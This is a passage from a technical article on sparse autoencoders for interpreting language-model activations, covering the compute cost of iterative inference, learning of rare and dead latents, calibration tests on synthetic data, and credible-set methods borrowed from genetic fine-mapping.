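| Ten BeFOND steps | 1.5 | 48 | 9 |
| 1,000 Gibbs sweeps | 75 | 2,400 | 460 |

Sparsity eliminates nearly all the computation in one of the two multiplications in each step. If only 800 latents have probabilities large enough to matter, computing the reconstruction from their columns takes 3.7 million operations instead of 2.4 billion. The comparison with every dictionary vector still takes 2.4 billion, because any latent might match. Ten steps then take 24 billion operations instead of 48 billion. Sparsity also halves the operations in a one-pass SAE, so the ratio between the two methods stays at ten.

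Vafaii and colleagues timed training on eight H200 GPUs. For about a million tokens at the largest dictionary size, BeFOND took 989 seconds and BatchTopK took 70, so BeFOND took 14 times as long. At the smallest size, it took 12 times as long. The number of operations needed for inference explains only about half of the difference. BeFOND averaged 16 steps per input during training, or 32 dense multiplications, compared with about five for an SAE's forward and backward passes. The dictionary update and the repeated fitting of the prior rates probably account for much of the rest. Software also affects the timings. The mean-field baseline used 20 steps per input but finished in 78 seconds, running in a different programming framework.

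BeFOND needs less data than BatchTopK but is not clearly faster overall. At the measured speed, BeFOND takes about 1.6 hours to process the 6 million tokens it needed to match Gemma Scope on single-latent probing. BatchTopK reached nearly the same accuracy after 50 million tokens, which take it about one hour.

The computation multiplies when researchers study more than one layer. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so ten steps at every layer would take as much computation as 240 forward passes. Training a BeFOND dictionary of the largest size for each layer, on 50 million tokens, would take about 15 days on the same eight GPUs.

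A new version of the model also needs new dictionaries, because SAE latents do not transfer between models. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds them from the model's actual activation vectors, adding those that the existing dictionary approximates worst. This takes about 1% of the time and data needed to train an SAE, which made it possible to build dictionaries for a model with 405 billion parameters on one consumer GPU. The reconstructions are usually less accurate than an SAE's.

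### Why rare latents learn slowly

Wider dictionaries contain more rare latents, and gradient descent learns these slowly. Suppose a latent is active on a share ρ of tokens and its dictionary vector is wrong by Δ. The gradient is proportional to Δ on tokens where the latent is active and zero elsewhere, so on average it is proportional to ρΔ. With learning rate η, the error shrinks as e^(−ηρt) over t steps. A latent active on one token in 100,000 needs 10,000 times as many steps as one active on one token in ten. Raising the learning rate for the whole dictionary would make the common latents overshoot.

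BeFOND multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, a step called Fisher preconditioning. The Fisher matrix measures how much a small change in the dictionary would change the model's predicted data distribution. Changing a rare latent's vector hardly affects that distribution, so the inverse enlarges the gradient for that vector.

For one batch, let E be the average of zzᵀ under the inferred probabilities, E_p the same average under the prior, and D* the dictionary that fits the batch best. With noise of standard deviation 1, ordinary gradient descent changes the dictionary at the rate

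−η(D − D*)E

The diagonal entries of E are the latents' activation rates. Fisher preconditioning changes the rate to

−η(D − D*)E E_p⁻¹

If E_p equals E, the two matrices cancel and every error shrinks as e^(−ηt), no matter how rare the latent is. Without preconditioning, the slowest error takes at least ρ_max/ρ_min times as long as the fastest, where ρ_max and ρ_min are the highest and lowest activation rates. Adam, the optimiser used to train most SAEs, solves part of this problem by dividing each gradient entry by its typical size. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with known codes, the ratio between the slowest and fastest times under Adam can still be as large as the square root of ρ_max/ρ_min.

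The theorem holds the inferred probabilities fixed during the update and requires E to be invertible, so every latent must have a nonzero probability of being active in the batch. The condition E_p = E requires more than matching each latent's activation rate, because E also contains how often each pair of latents is active together. An independent prior with one rate per latent would get these entries wrong for correlated features. BeFOND instead computes E_p from the probabilities at the previous inference step, which brings E_p closer to E. If the two matrices agree to within a fraction ε, errors still shrink at a rate of at least (1 − ε)η.

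However, preconditioning can't make up for missing data. A latent that is active on one token in a million is active only about 50 times in 50 million tokens. By the earlier estimate of 16/√N, the error in its unit-length vector would be more than 2, even if the codes were known.

Vafaii and colleagues tested the method on their artificial data with 16,384 features, whose activation rates ranged from 0.0005 to 0.4. They compared three versions, one that used natural gradients for both inference and learning, one that used them only for inference, and one that used ordinary gradients for both. They scored the dictionaries by the average alignment between learned and true directions, where 1 is perfect. The version with natural gradients for both reached 0.500 after 1,000 updates, higher than either of the others after 100,000. This supports the theorem, but each version had its own tuned settings,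 so the gradient rule may not explain all of the difference.

### Dead latents and noisy gates

Latents that are too rare to learn can stop activating altogether, and the same artificial data show how common this is. A latent counts as dead if it is inactive on all of a million test inputs. The F1 score is calculated over the rarest quarter of features.

| Method | Alignment | Rare-feature F1 | Dead latents of 16,384 |
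|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| Mean-field | 0.784 | 0.726 | 570 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.813 | 0.824 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.952 | 0.3 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 0.812 | 0.585 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.861 | 0.729 | 367 |

A dead latent takes as much computation in a dense multiplication as a live one, so about half of the JumpReLU encoder's work was wasted. The modified versions include measures against dead latents, such as resetting inactive ones to directions the SAE reconstructs poorly. These changes closed most of the gap in alignment, which means much of BeFOND's original lead came from weak baselines. Matching pursuit had almost no dead latents but still recovered the features less accurately than BeFOND, so keeping latents alive is not enough to match it. BeFOND also kept every prior rate above 1 in 100,000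 in this test, which prevents a latent's rate from getting stuck at zero, as it can in EM.

Sparse VAEs that sample their gates also have noisy gradients. Suppose 50 other gates are each open half of the time, and opening any gate changes the loss by the same amount. If the score-function estimator subtracts the average loss, a gate that is open half of the time needs about 50 draws before the noise in its gradient is as small as the gradient itself, while a gate that is open on 0.1% of draws needs about 13,500.

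BeFOND avoids this noise by not sampling. For independent binary latents and a linear decoder, the expected squared error has an exact formula:

‖x − Dr‖² + Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)‖dᵢ‖²

The second term is the extra error from uncertainty about which latents are active. The formula is simple only because the approximation treats the latents as independent, so it avoids the noise but loses information about which latents replace each other.

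### Does iterative inference find better features?

The evidence that more computation per token improves results is mixed. The simplest method that uses more computation is matching pursuit, which adds latents one at a time. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an SAE around matching pursuit to capture features that form hierarchies.

In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained these SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Each iteration takes as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder. Without a limit on iterations, training could take more than 100 hours on one GPU, compared with about 2 hours for an ordinary SAE. Limits of 300 and 400 iterations reduced this to about a day.

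These SAEs reconstructed activations better but did worse on sparse probing and had more feature absorption, in which a general latent stays off because a narrower one has taken over part of its direction. Chanin suspects that the more flexible encoder finds ways to improve reconstruction without learning the model's features. He says the analysis is not rigorous, but the results contrast notably with those on the artificial data, which come from a sparse linear model. Matching pursuit assumes such a model, and language-model activations may not fit it.

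Another explanation is that the dictionary limits the results more than the encoder does. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data, using combinations of features that had not occurred together in training. Keeping the SAE's dictionary but replacing its encoder with FISTA, a fast version of proximal gradient descent, did not close the gap mentioned earlier. With the true dictionary, however, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale tested. The SAE's dictionary vectors pointed in substantially wrong directions, so even an exact posterior would have given probabilities for the wrong features.

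Iterative methods that learn their own dictionary did better than SAEs at small scale, but they also failed when the number of features became large. However, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that one such method beat TopK SAEs in probing on all eight Gemma 2 2B data sets. This result conflicts with Chanin's, so "iterative inference" is too broad a category to judge as a whole.

The benefit of more inference steps also depends on the task. Vafaii and colleagues varied the number of BeFOND steps from 1 to 40 on Gemma 2 2B. Sparse probing was best within the first few steps, while interventions on RAVEL generally improved with more. They also cite experiments by Wenjie Sun, Di Wang and Lijie Hu that solved for each code separately. This split features more on Gemma and produced more dead latents on one Pythia model, but generally improved interventions on another.

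More training may not correct a bad dictionary. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 ReLU SAEs on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the SAEs recovered the full dictionary, and their codes had 10 to 28 times the true density of active latents. Doubling the training time in one setting raised the typical alignment with the true features only from 0.727 to 0.729. The experiment had no iterative baseline, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from the encoder.

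Even with a perfect encoder, dictionary size would have no natural limit. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studied the optimal solutions to the L1-penalised problem, with no restriction on the encoder. As the dictionary grows, the optimal solution keeps dividing the data into finer categories until every direction in the data has its own latent. Researchers therefore can't expect to reach a width at which the list of features is complete and the compute needed for inference stops rising.

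### Cheaper approximations

The most promising way to reduce the computation is to shortlist candidate latents and run careful inference only on those, as in select-and-sample. Scoring all 524,288 latents once takes 2.4 billion operations. For a shortlist of 200 binary latents, computing all their overlaps and running 1,000 Gibbs sweeps adds less than 0.3 billion. The same sweeps over the full dictionary would take 2,400 billion. The samples also show which shortlisted latents replace each other, which BeFOND cannot represent. A second scoring pass, to catch active latents that the first missed, would take another 2.4 billion operations.

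Sparse updates keep the whole dictionary but recalculate only what has changed. They use a stored table of the dot products between all dictionary vectors. When 50 latents change, the program can update every score from 50 columns of this table. For 16,384 latents, the table takes up 1.1 gigabytes, and the update needs 1.6 million operations instead of 75 million. For 524,288 latents, the table would take up 1.1 terabytes. Keeping only the 100 largest dot products per latent makes the table small enough to store, but the many small ones left out can add up. With 50 active latents of equal strength and dot products typically 0.02 in size, they would shift each score by about 15% of that strength.

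A fast encoder can also supply a starting point for a few iterations. One encoder pass and two dense BeFOND steps take about 12 billion operations, a quarter as many as ten steps. This saves time only if the refinement improves the encoder's answer. If the encoder correctly gave both latents in the earlier two-latent example a probability of 0.43, mean-field updates would make this answer worse by moving the probabilities to 0.74 and less than 0.01. A few Gibbs sweeps would not have this bias, but their estimates would be noisy.

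Researchers could also reserve full inference for the inputs they want to audit. At ten trillion operations a second, roughly the rate per GPU in BeFOND's timed run, ten steps would take one GPU about 8 minutes for 100,000 tokens and 8 weeks for a billion. A thousand Gibbs sweeps on the 100,000 tokens would take almost 7 hours at the same rate, and probably longer in practice because the sampler updates latents one at a time.

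An audit of this kind uses the existing dictionary, so it can correct errors in the encoder but not wrong directions in the dictionary. If researchers audit only tokens on which the encoder switched a latent on, they can find false positives for that latent but not false negatives. A random sample can reveal both, but if a feature occurs once in a million tokens, a sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one example.

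## Testing whether activation probabilities are calibrated

A calibration test needs a record of which latents were truly active. Language models don't provide one, so the test has to begin with artificial data.

### Data with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a generator of artificial data that suits this purpose. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active in each activation vector. The artificial data in BeFOND's tests had the same size and the same range of activation rates. An active feature typically has a strength between 4 and 5. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at once.

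The standard data contain no noise, so with the true dictionary the correct probabilities are practically all 0 or 1. This is because if 34 features in general position produce a 768-entry vector, any other code that reproduces it exactly must have at least 735 active latents. Testing calibration therefore requires adding noise. For a feature of strength 4.5 that is active on 0.3% of tokens, ignoring overlap with other features, more than 99.9% of activations still get a probability above one half when the noise has standard deviation 0.5 in every entry. With a standard deviation of 1, which makes the noise vector about as long as the activation vector, the share falls to 83%, leaving enough doubtful cases for a test.

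The standard data also contain few pairs of features with similar directions. On average, a feature's largest cosine with any other is about 0.15, so the ambiguity between two vectors with a cosine of 0.9 hardly ever arises. Someone who wants to test explaining away should add a few hundred pairs with cosines between 0.5 and 0.9.

The test itself has five steps.

1. Switch off the correlations and trees, so that features are independent, as most priors assume. Generate separate sets of vectors for training, matching and testing, and record which features have a coefficient above zero in each vector.
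2. Compute inclusion probabilities with the true dictionary, rates and noise level. Any miscalibration then comes from the inference method. Repeat with a learned dictionary.
3. Match each learned latent to a true feature by the cosine between their vectors.
4. Sort all latent-token pairs into bins by stated probability. For each bin, plot the average stated probability against the share of pairs in which the matched feature was active.
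5. Compute the log score and the calibration error.

The record in the first step should be based on each feature's coefficient rather than the generator's on/off draw, because the generator can switch a feature on and then set its strength to zero. This is very rare with the standard settings, but it happens to about a third of switched-on features in a variant where strengths have a standard deviation of 10.

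Latents also need to be matched to features carefully. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match them one-to-one when scoring the dictionary, but let several latents share a feature when scoring activations. They also ignore the sign of the cosine, which is unsuitable for non-negative codes because a latent pointing away from a feature doesn't detect it. A latent whose best cosine is 0.5 probably mixes several features, so its probabilities can fail the calibration test even if inference is perfect. Reporting calibration separately for well-matched and badly matched latents shows how much of the error comes from the dictionary.

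### Reading the diagram and the scores

The plot in the fourth step is a reliability diagram. A calibrated method gives points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one gives points below it at high probabilities. The bins should be narrow near zero, where nearly all the pairs are. If 600 of the 1,000 pairs in a bin are active, the standard error of that share is about 0.015, assuming the pairs are independent. Pairs from the same token usually aren't independent, so resampling whole tokens is a safer way to estimate the error.

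The log score is the average over all pairs of −ln r when the latent is active and −ln(1 − r) when it is not. Lower is better, and the expected score is lowest when r is the true probability. If the true probability is 0.6, the expected score is 0.67 when r is 0.6 and 0.98 when r is 0.9. A single active latent with a stated probability of zero makes the score infinite, so researchers should compute the score before applying any cutoff that sets small probabilities to zero.

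The calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed frequency across bins, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. This weighting can hide large errors in bins with few pairs. Suppose that among a million latent-token pairs, 1,000 receive a probability of 0.9 but only 600 of them are active. The remaining 999,000 receive 0.001, and 999 of them are active, as stated. The gap of 0.3 in the upper bin adds 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003 to the average, and the other bin adds nothing. A calibration error of 0.0003 looks excellent, but someone reading the list of probable features sees only the 1,000 pairs in the upper bin, and 40% of those are inactive instead of the expected 10%.

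The log score barely changes either. It is 0.0089 here, compared with 0.0086 if the method had output 0.6. However, it does penalise a method that doesn't distinguish between pairs. Giving every pair the overall rate of 0.0016 brings the calibration error to zero but raises the log score to 0.0119.

High-probability bins should be reported separately, with the number of pairs, the number active and an error bar for each bin above about 0.1. Rare and common features should also be reported separately. If one latent is always active when assigned a probability of 0.9 and another is active only 80% of the time at that probability, the two together can look perfectly calibrated.

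### Breaking one assumption at a time

Passing this test shows that a method works when its assumptions hold. Next, a researcher can change the data while keeping the method fixed, or give the method a wrong setting. The one-latent example from the section on priors (rate 0.01, noise 1, slab 3) shows how large the effects of such changes can be. The counts below are expected counts per million latent-token pairs.

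| Error in the model | Active, probability above 0.9 | Inactive, probability above 0.9 | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,840 | 26 | 99% |
| Assumes noise of 0.8 | 2,905 | 822 | 78% |
| Assumes noise of 1.25 | 919 | fewer than 1 | above 99% |
| Omits a dense background | 2,013 | 1,773 | 53% |

Assuming too little noise makes some inactive features look active, and assuming too much hides half of the activations to which the correct model would assign high probability. Learning the noise level doesn't solve this problem, because the learned value is an average over all entries and tokens.

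The last row adds a background that varies along a single direction with a standard deviation of 3 and is missing from the dictionary. A latent with a cosine of 0.3 to that direction picks up extra variation in its score, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The frequently active latents in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* would resemble this background if the dictionary failed to learn them. One direction barely changes the average noise over 768 entries, so a model that assumes equal noise everywhere won't account for it. Rescaling the activations so that every direction has equal variance would reduce the effect.

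When features are correlated, the overall calibration diagram can look perfect even if the probabilities are wrong for some groups of tokens. In the earlier example of the scientist and Einstein latents, an independent prior gives Einstein a probability of one half when its score is 3.57, and Einstein is active on half of the tokens with that score. But among those tokens, Einstein is active on 96% of the ones where its parent, the scientist latent, is active, and on none of the others. Researchers can find this error by drawing separate diagrams for tokens with and without the parent. SynthSAEBench is useful for this test because it adjusts the underlying rates to keep each feature's overall rate roughly constant when the trees are switched on, so a change in calibration comes mainly from the dependence between features.

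Artificial data can't establish how severe these problems are in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, the right correlations or the right depth of hierarchy, and that real networks may contain phenomena they didn't think to model.

### Labelled concepts and split data

The true features behind real activations are unknown, but labelled concepts can be used in their place. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard SAE benchmarks and found the suite of 113 labelled classification tasks the most reliable. Repeating its single-latent test on the same SAE with different random seeds changed the accuracy by only about 0.001. By contrast, two tests that remove latents could give an SAE worse scores the longer it trained. The suite reports accuracy, but its labels can also be used to test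 calibration. A researcher would use half of the labelled texts to choose the latent that best detects each concept, then draw a reliability diagram on the other half.

This test can produce a bad diagram even when the probabilities are good. As Chanin notes, a concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. On a lowercase letter, the capital latent correctly gets a probability near zero, but this counts as a miss because the label covers both cases. The diagram can also be misleading if the feature is more or less common in the labelled set than in ordinary text. If a feature occurs on one token in a hundred and the labelled set has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a correct probability of 0.5 should become 0.99, because the prior odds are 99 times as high. A label may also describe a whole text while the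 latent responds to a few of its tokens, or the language model may not represent the concept at all.

One test that needs no labels is to split the texts at random, train a dictionary on each half, match the latents, and compare the two dictionaries' inclusion probabilities on the same new tokens. Large disagreements would reveal the uncertainty about the dictionary described earlier, although some may arise because one dictionary splits a feature that the other keeps whole.

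Agreement is weak evidence of calibration, since both halves share the same assumptions. If both models assume noise of 0.8 when the true level is 1, a chance fluctuation in an activation vector raises the latent's score under both dictionaries. They then agree on the same false presences. (Geneticists have a better check, because they can see whether a finding replicates in new people.)

### When the exact posterior finds the right support

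In the same paper that criticised the Laplace posterior, Castillo and colleagues give conditions under which a spike-and-slab posterior with a Laplace slab identifies the active coefficients. If the prior penalises extra coefficients strongly enough, the total posterior probability of supports that contain every active coefficient plus at least one inactive one tends to zero, however weak the active coefficients are. The posterior also includes every coefficient above a detection threshold. When all active coefficients exceed that threshold, the posterior concentrates on the correct support, and its credible limits for those coefficients have the stated coverage.

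The threshold depends on how much the dictionary vectors overlap. For K vectors of length one and noise of 1, the lowest threshold is a constant times √(ln K), and √(ln K) is 3.1 for 16,384 latents. This holds only if the number of active latents is at most an eighth of the reciprocal of the largest cosine between any two vectors. With 34 active, no cosine could exceed 0.004. With a largest cosine of 0.15, the condition fails even for one active latent. Castillo and colleagues also prove a version with a weaker overlap condition, where the threshold grows with the square root of the number of active latents. For 34 active latents, that threshold is at least 18 times the constant, while the features in SynthSAEBench have strengths of 4 to 5. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a posterior may find the right support even when they are far from met, but the theorems don't guarantee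 it.

The prior is a further obstacle to calibration, because selecting the correct support in the limit requires a different prior from stating correct probabilities in borderline cases. To exclude superfluous coefficients, the prior probability must fall by more than a factor of K with each additional coefficient. If latents are independent with a common rate, that rate must be below about 1/K², apart from constants, or one in 270 million for 16,384 latents. The true average rate in SynthSAEBench is about one in 500. With standard deviations of 3 for the slab and 1 for the noise, the stricter rate would raise the score at which a latent's probability of being active passes one half from 4.0 to 6.8. A prior strict enough for the theorem would therefore give many active latents probabilities that are far too low.

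### Why weak coefficients go uncovered

Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which a 95% interval contains a coefficient's true value. No sparse method can guarantee coverage for weak coefficients without losing the advantage it gets from sparsity. In *Uncertainty quantification for the horseshoe*, van der Pas, Szabó and van der Vaart (2016) show where coverage fails under the horseshoe prior when each coefficient has its own measurement. As active coefficients become rarer, the intervals cover nearly all coefficients that are very close to zero and nearly all that are clearly above the detection threshold. The chance of covering any coefficient in between tends to zero, even if every interval is widened by a fixed factor.

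The one-latent spike-and-slab example behaves similarly. If the true coefficient is 2, the score is typically around 2, which gives an inclusion probability of 0.02 and a 95% interval that contains only zero. The interval includes other values only when the inclusion probability exceeds 0.05, which requires a score of at least 2.5. This happens in about 31% of experiments, so the interval covers the true value at most 31% of the time.

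The posterior can still be calibrated, because calibration averages over all the strengths that the prior allows, while coverage is measured at one fixed strength over repeated noise draws. If the model is correct, 2% of all latents with a probability of 0.02 are active, but a feature that always has a strength of 2 will usually get that probability even though it is active. A synthetic test should therefore also report how often the method detects features of each true strength. These detection rates shouldn't go into the reliability diagram, since even an exact posterior looks miscalibrated when a researcher selects cases by their true values.

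*Spike and slab empirical Bayes sparse credible sets* (Castillo and Szabó, 2018) proves that credible sets from spike-and-slab posteriors have the stated coverage when the prior rate is estimated from the data and an extra condition holds. The condition is roughly that the coefficients too weak to detect don't add up to too much. The paper also proves that this condition can't be weakened much.

With few coefficients, a researcher can sometimes correct for intervals that cover the true value too rarely by choosing a higher credible level. Pal and Ghosal (2024), in *Coverage of Credible Sets for Regression under Variable Selection*, calculate the level needed for a different kind of sparse posterior, whose intervals cover nonzero coefficients less often than stated. Their result requires more measurements than coefficients, and the simple correction also requires a predictor uncorrelated with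 the rest. An overcomplete dictionary violates both requirements.

### Coverage under the mean-field approximation

The mean-field approximation adds errors of its own. In *Spike and slab variational Bayes for high dimensional logistic regression*, Ray, Szabó and Clara (2020) measured the coverage of the approximation's 95% intervals in four simulated settings, each with 500 coefficients, 250 observations and independent predictors.

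| Nonzero coefficients | Scale of predictors | Coverage, nonzero | Coverage, zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, each equal to 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5, each equal to 4 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 10, each equal to 6 | 2 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 15, between −2 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.99 |

Ray and colleagues attribute the 0.38 to small coefficients, which even an exact posterior would not cover consistently. In that setting, coverage over all 500 coefficients is 97%, above the nominal level, because 485 of them are zero. Calibration error averaged over all latents similarly hides failures among the active ones.

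Correlated predictors cause a failure even when coefficients aren't weak. Castillo, L'Huillier and colleagues tested mean-field intervals for one coefficient in linear regression (*A variational Bayes approach to inference for low-dimensional parameters*, 2026). Coverage was 0.954 with uncorrelated predictors, between 0.71 and 0.75 in three settings with correlations of 0.25 or 0.5, and 0.014 at a correlation of 0.9.

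The intervals are too narrow because mean-field inference computes the uncertainty of each coefficient as if the others were known. For two coefficients whose columns have a correlation of 0.9, the true standard deviation is 2.3 times the computed one. In the worst setting, ten coefficients were active, which raises the factor to about 3 and would by itself lower coverage to about 49%. Coverage fell further because the estimates at the centre of the intervals missed a true value of 5.3 by 3.6 on average. This probably happened because the algorithm often settled on the wrong coefficients.

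Their remedy transforms the problem so that the coefficient of interest is independent of the others under the posterior. It then computes that part exactly and uses mean-field inference for the rest. Coverage in the same settings was between 0.94 and 1.00, with little extra computation. This method could suit an audit of one chosen latent. However, it gives that latent's coefficient a continuous distribution with no spike at zero, so it produces an interval for the latent's strength rather than an inclusion probability.

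### Fitting a calibration curve to an ordinary SAE

Researchers can get probabilities with much less computation by leaving the SAE unchanged and calibrating its scores afterwards. They record a latent's pre-activation, its score before the encoder zeroes anything, on tokens labelled by whether the feature is active. Platt scaling fits a sigmoid, S(ay + b), that maps the score y to the probability that the feature is active. Isotonic regression instead fits a curve of any shape that never decreases. The fitted curve converts new scores into probabilities with almost no computation, and researchers test it on a separate set of labelled tokens.

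If a latent is binary and its vector is perpendicular to all others, the exact inclusion probability is a sigmoid of the score, so Platt scaling can recover it. The researcher doesn't need to know the prior rate, the noise level or the arbitrary scale of the encoder, because the fit accounts for them. For a latent with non-negative, varying strength, the exact probability still rises with the score but is not a sigmoid, and isotonic regression can fit it.

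A calibration curve on a single projection may still work well when there is mild overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features on the standard SynthSAEBench data. Each classifier used a single weighted sum of the activation vector and almost always ranked vectors with the feature above those without it. The average F1 was 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. A calibration curve on a good projection would therefore be hard to improve on for these data. The classifiers' own outputs aren't calibrated, though, because the training loss gave extra weight to positive examples. For a feature active on one token in a hundred, giving the two classes equal total weight multiplies the odds by 99, so an output of 0.5 means a probability of 0.01. Dividing the odds by the weight corrects this.

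In real SAEs, a latent's margin above the TopK cutoff also helps predict whether it will stay active when the text is paraphrased. In the earlier paraphrase tests by Huang and colleagues, if one latent that stayed active and one that dropped out are picked at random, the first has the larger margin 73% of the time at layer 8 of GPT-2, and 75% to 85% of the time at six other layers. A calibration curve could turn this margin into a probability of surviving a paraphrase, but not into the probability that the feature is present.

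A calibration curve that maps each projection to a probability cannot account for explaining away. For the earlier pair of vectors with length 3 and cosine 0.9, three inputs with the same projection on the first vector had exact probabilities of 0.07, 0.43 and 0.71. The curve has to give all three the same probability, which would be 0.40 if they were equally common. Its reliability diagram would then be perfect, but its log score would be worse than that of the exact probabilities because it loses the differences between the inputs.

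The curve can also fail when the texts change. Suppose both latents in the pair are active on 5% of tokens when the researcher fits the curve. If the first latent's score is 8.55, the score at the midpoint between the two vectors, the curve gives a probability of 0.43 that it is active. In a new set of texts, the second latent is active on half of the tokens and the first still on 5%. A score of 8.55 now comes mostly from the second latent, and the first is active on only 5% of the tokens with that score, but the curve still gives 0.43. A Bayesian method that used the old rates would also be wrong, but it can estimate new rates from unlabelled activations, while refitting the curve requires new labels.

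The main difficulty with post-hoc calibration is getting enough labels. For a feature that occurs on one token in 100,000, a random sample needs ten million labelled tokens to contain about 100 positive examples. Fitting one calibration curve to many latents reduces the number of labels needed, but assumes that a given score corresponds to the same probability for every latent.

Calibrating a latent's score together with the scores of the few latents that overlap with it most would recover some of the explaining away without running inference for each token. A useful comparison would therefore include a calibration curve fitted to the latent's score alone, a curve that also uses the overlapping latents' scores, and the posterior probabilities. All three should be evaluated on the same test tokens, using the log score and calibration in the high-probability bins. If the posterior doesn't beat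 the curves on strongly overlapping pairs, its extra computation has no benefit for those pairs.

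## How inclusion probabilities have fared in genetics

Geneticists have published inclusion probabilities for well over a decade and can partly check them on real data. The probabilities did well in early simulations, but later checks on real data found signs of overconfidence. Some of the likely causes also apply to language models.

### Many correlated variants, few causal ones

A genome-wide association study measures a trait such as height in many people and tests whether carriers of a particular genetic variant differ in it. A positive result rarely identifies the cause, because people inherit neighbouring variants together. Fine-mapping tries to work out which of these correlated variants affect the trait. Almost all fine-mapping methods rely on multiple regression, as Li and Zhou (2025) note in *Towards improved fine-mapping of candidate causal variants*:

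y = Xb + noise

Here y holds one trait value per person, the genotype matrix X has a row for each person and a column for each variant, and b holds the variants' effects, nearly all of which are zero. Sparse coding uses the same linear model, with the activation vector as y, the dictionary as X and the code as b.

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*, used real genotypes in which a typical variant had a correlation above 0.9 with eight others. They illustrated the difficulty this causes with four variants. Variants 1 and 2 are identical in the data, as are variants 3 and 4, and the true causes are 1 and 4. The data cannot distinguish the members of a pair, so each of the four combinations with one variant from each pair has a posterior probability of about 0.25, and every variant has an inclusion probability of 0.5. The inclusion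 probabilities would be the same if the causes were equally likely to be 1 and 2 together or 3 and 4 together.

Credible sets preserve the information missing from this list. A 95% credible set is a group of variants with at least a 95% posterior probability of containing one or more causal variants. In the example, the correct report is two credible sets, {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

### How SuSiE finds credible sets

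Wang and colleagues' method, SuSiE ("sum of single effects"), starts from a model in which exactly one variant has an effect. The posterior for this model is easy to compute because, with p variants, there are only p candidates for the one with the effect. SuSiE regresses the trait on each variant separately, multiplies the evidence for each variant by its prior probability, and rescales the products so that they sum to one.

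With the same noise and slab as in the one-latent example, a variant's weight is proportional to e^(0.45 × score²). Three variants with equal prior probabilities and scores of 5.0, 4.9 and 3.0 have posterior probabilities of 0.61, 0.39 and 0.0005. Adding variants from most to least probable until the total passes 0.95 gives a credible set of the first two. The one-latent formula, applied to each variant separately, would give both a probability of about 0.99.

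To allow several causes, SuSiE writes b as a sum of L vectors, each with one nonzero entry. Its fitting loop has four steps.

1. Set all L effects to zero.
2. Choose one effect and subtract the expected contributions of the others from the trait.
3. Fit the single-effect model to what remains, which gives a probability for every variant and an expected effect size.
4. Move on to the next effect, and keep cycling through all L until the results stop changing.

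Like SuSiE, matching pursuit works on what earlier choices have left unexplained, but it selects one variant at each step and keeps it. SuSiE keeps a distribution over variants and revises early choices. In one simulation, the variant most strongly associated with the trait had no effect but was correlated with two variants that did. SuSiE's first pass put it in a credible set. After ten passes, SuSiE reported two credible sets, each containing one of the two causal variants, and the misleading variant was in neither.

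SuSiE is a variational method, like mean-field inference, but it makes a different independence assumption. It treats the L effects as independent and assumes that each effect comes from exactly one variant. If two variants are identical and have the same prior, SuSiE gives them the same probability. When L is too large, the surplus effects spread over many unrelated variants. SuSiE removes the resulting sets with a purity filter, which by default discards any set containing two variants with an absolute correlation below 0.5.

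### Credible sets for overlapping latents

The same approach would suit the earlier pair of latents with cosine 0.9, where the input lay midway between the two vectors and mean-field inference arbitrarily favoured one. A single-effect model with a "neither" option gives a probability of 0.429 to each latent and 0.142 to neither. This differs from the exact posterior only by leaving out the 0.0004 probability that both are active. A tool could then report an 86% probability that one of the two is active, with each equally likely. Without the "neither" option, this probability would be 100%. With the vectors doubled in length, the case in which Gibbs sampling usually got stuck on one latent, the pair would form a 95% credible set.

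Credible sets cannot represent alternatives that involve combinations of variables. Suppose an activation vector fits either one "Einstein" latent or a "scientist" latent plus a "physics" latent. Single effects can represent "one of these three", but not "either this one or those two". SuSiE would probably return one explanation with high confidence. Callahan and Zhu (2026), in *SuSiNE*, found that a single SuSiE run on genetic data can miss alternatives that fit equally well. Their method combines many runs that start from different settings.

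A large dictionary would also require a lot of computation, because updating each effect means comparing what remains of the input with every dictionary vector. With 524,288 latents and 50 effects on Gemma 2 2B, ten passes would take about as many operations as 230 forward passes of the model. Using only a shortlist of dictionary vectors would avoid most of this computation. Convergence is less certain, because Wang and colleagues saw problems in experiments with 200 effects among 1,000 variables, and a token can have far more active latents than a stretch of DNA has causal variants.

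### Calibration in simulations

Wang and colleagues tested SuSiE on genotypes from 574 people. For each of 150 genes, they took 1,000 nearby variants, chose one to five as causes, and generated trait values from the regression model. Across 6,000 simulated data sets, the inclusion probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. The next table shows how often a 95% credible set contained a true cause (coverage) and what share of true causes appeared in any set (power).

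| True causes | Coverage | Power | Median size of a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 6 |
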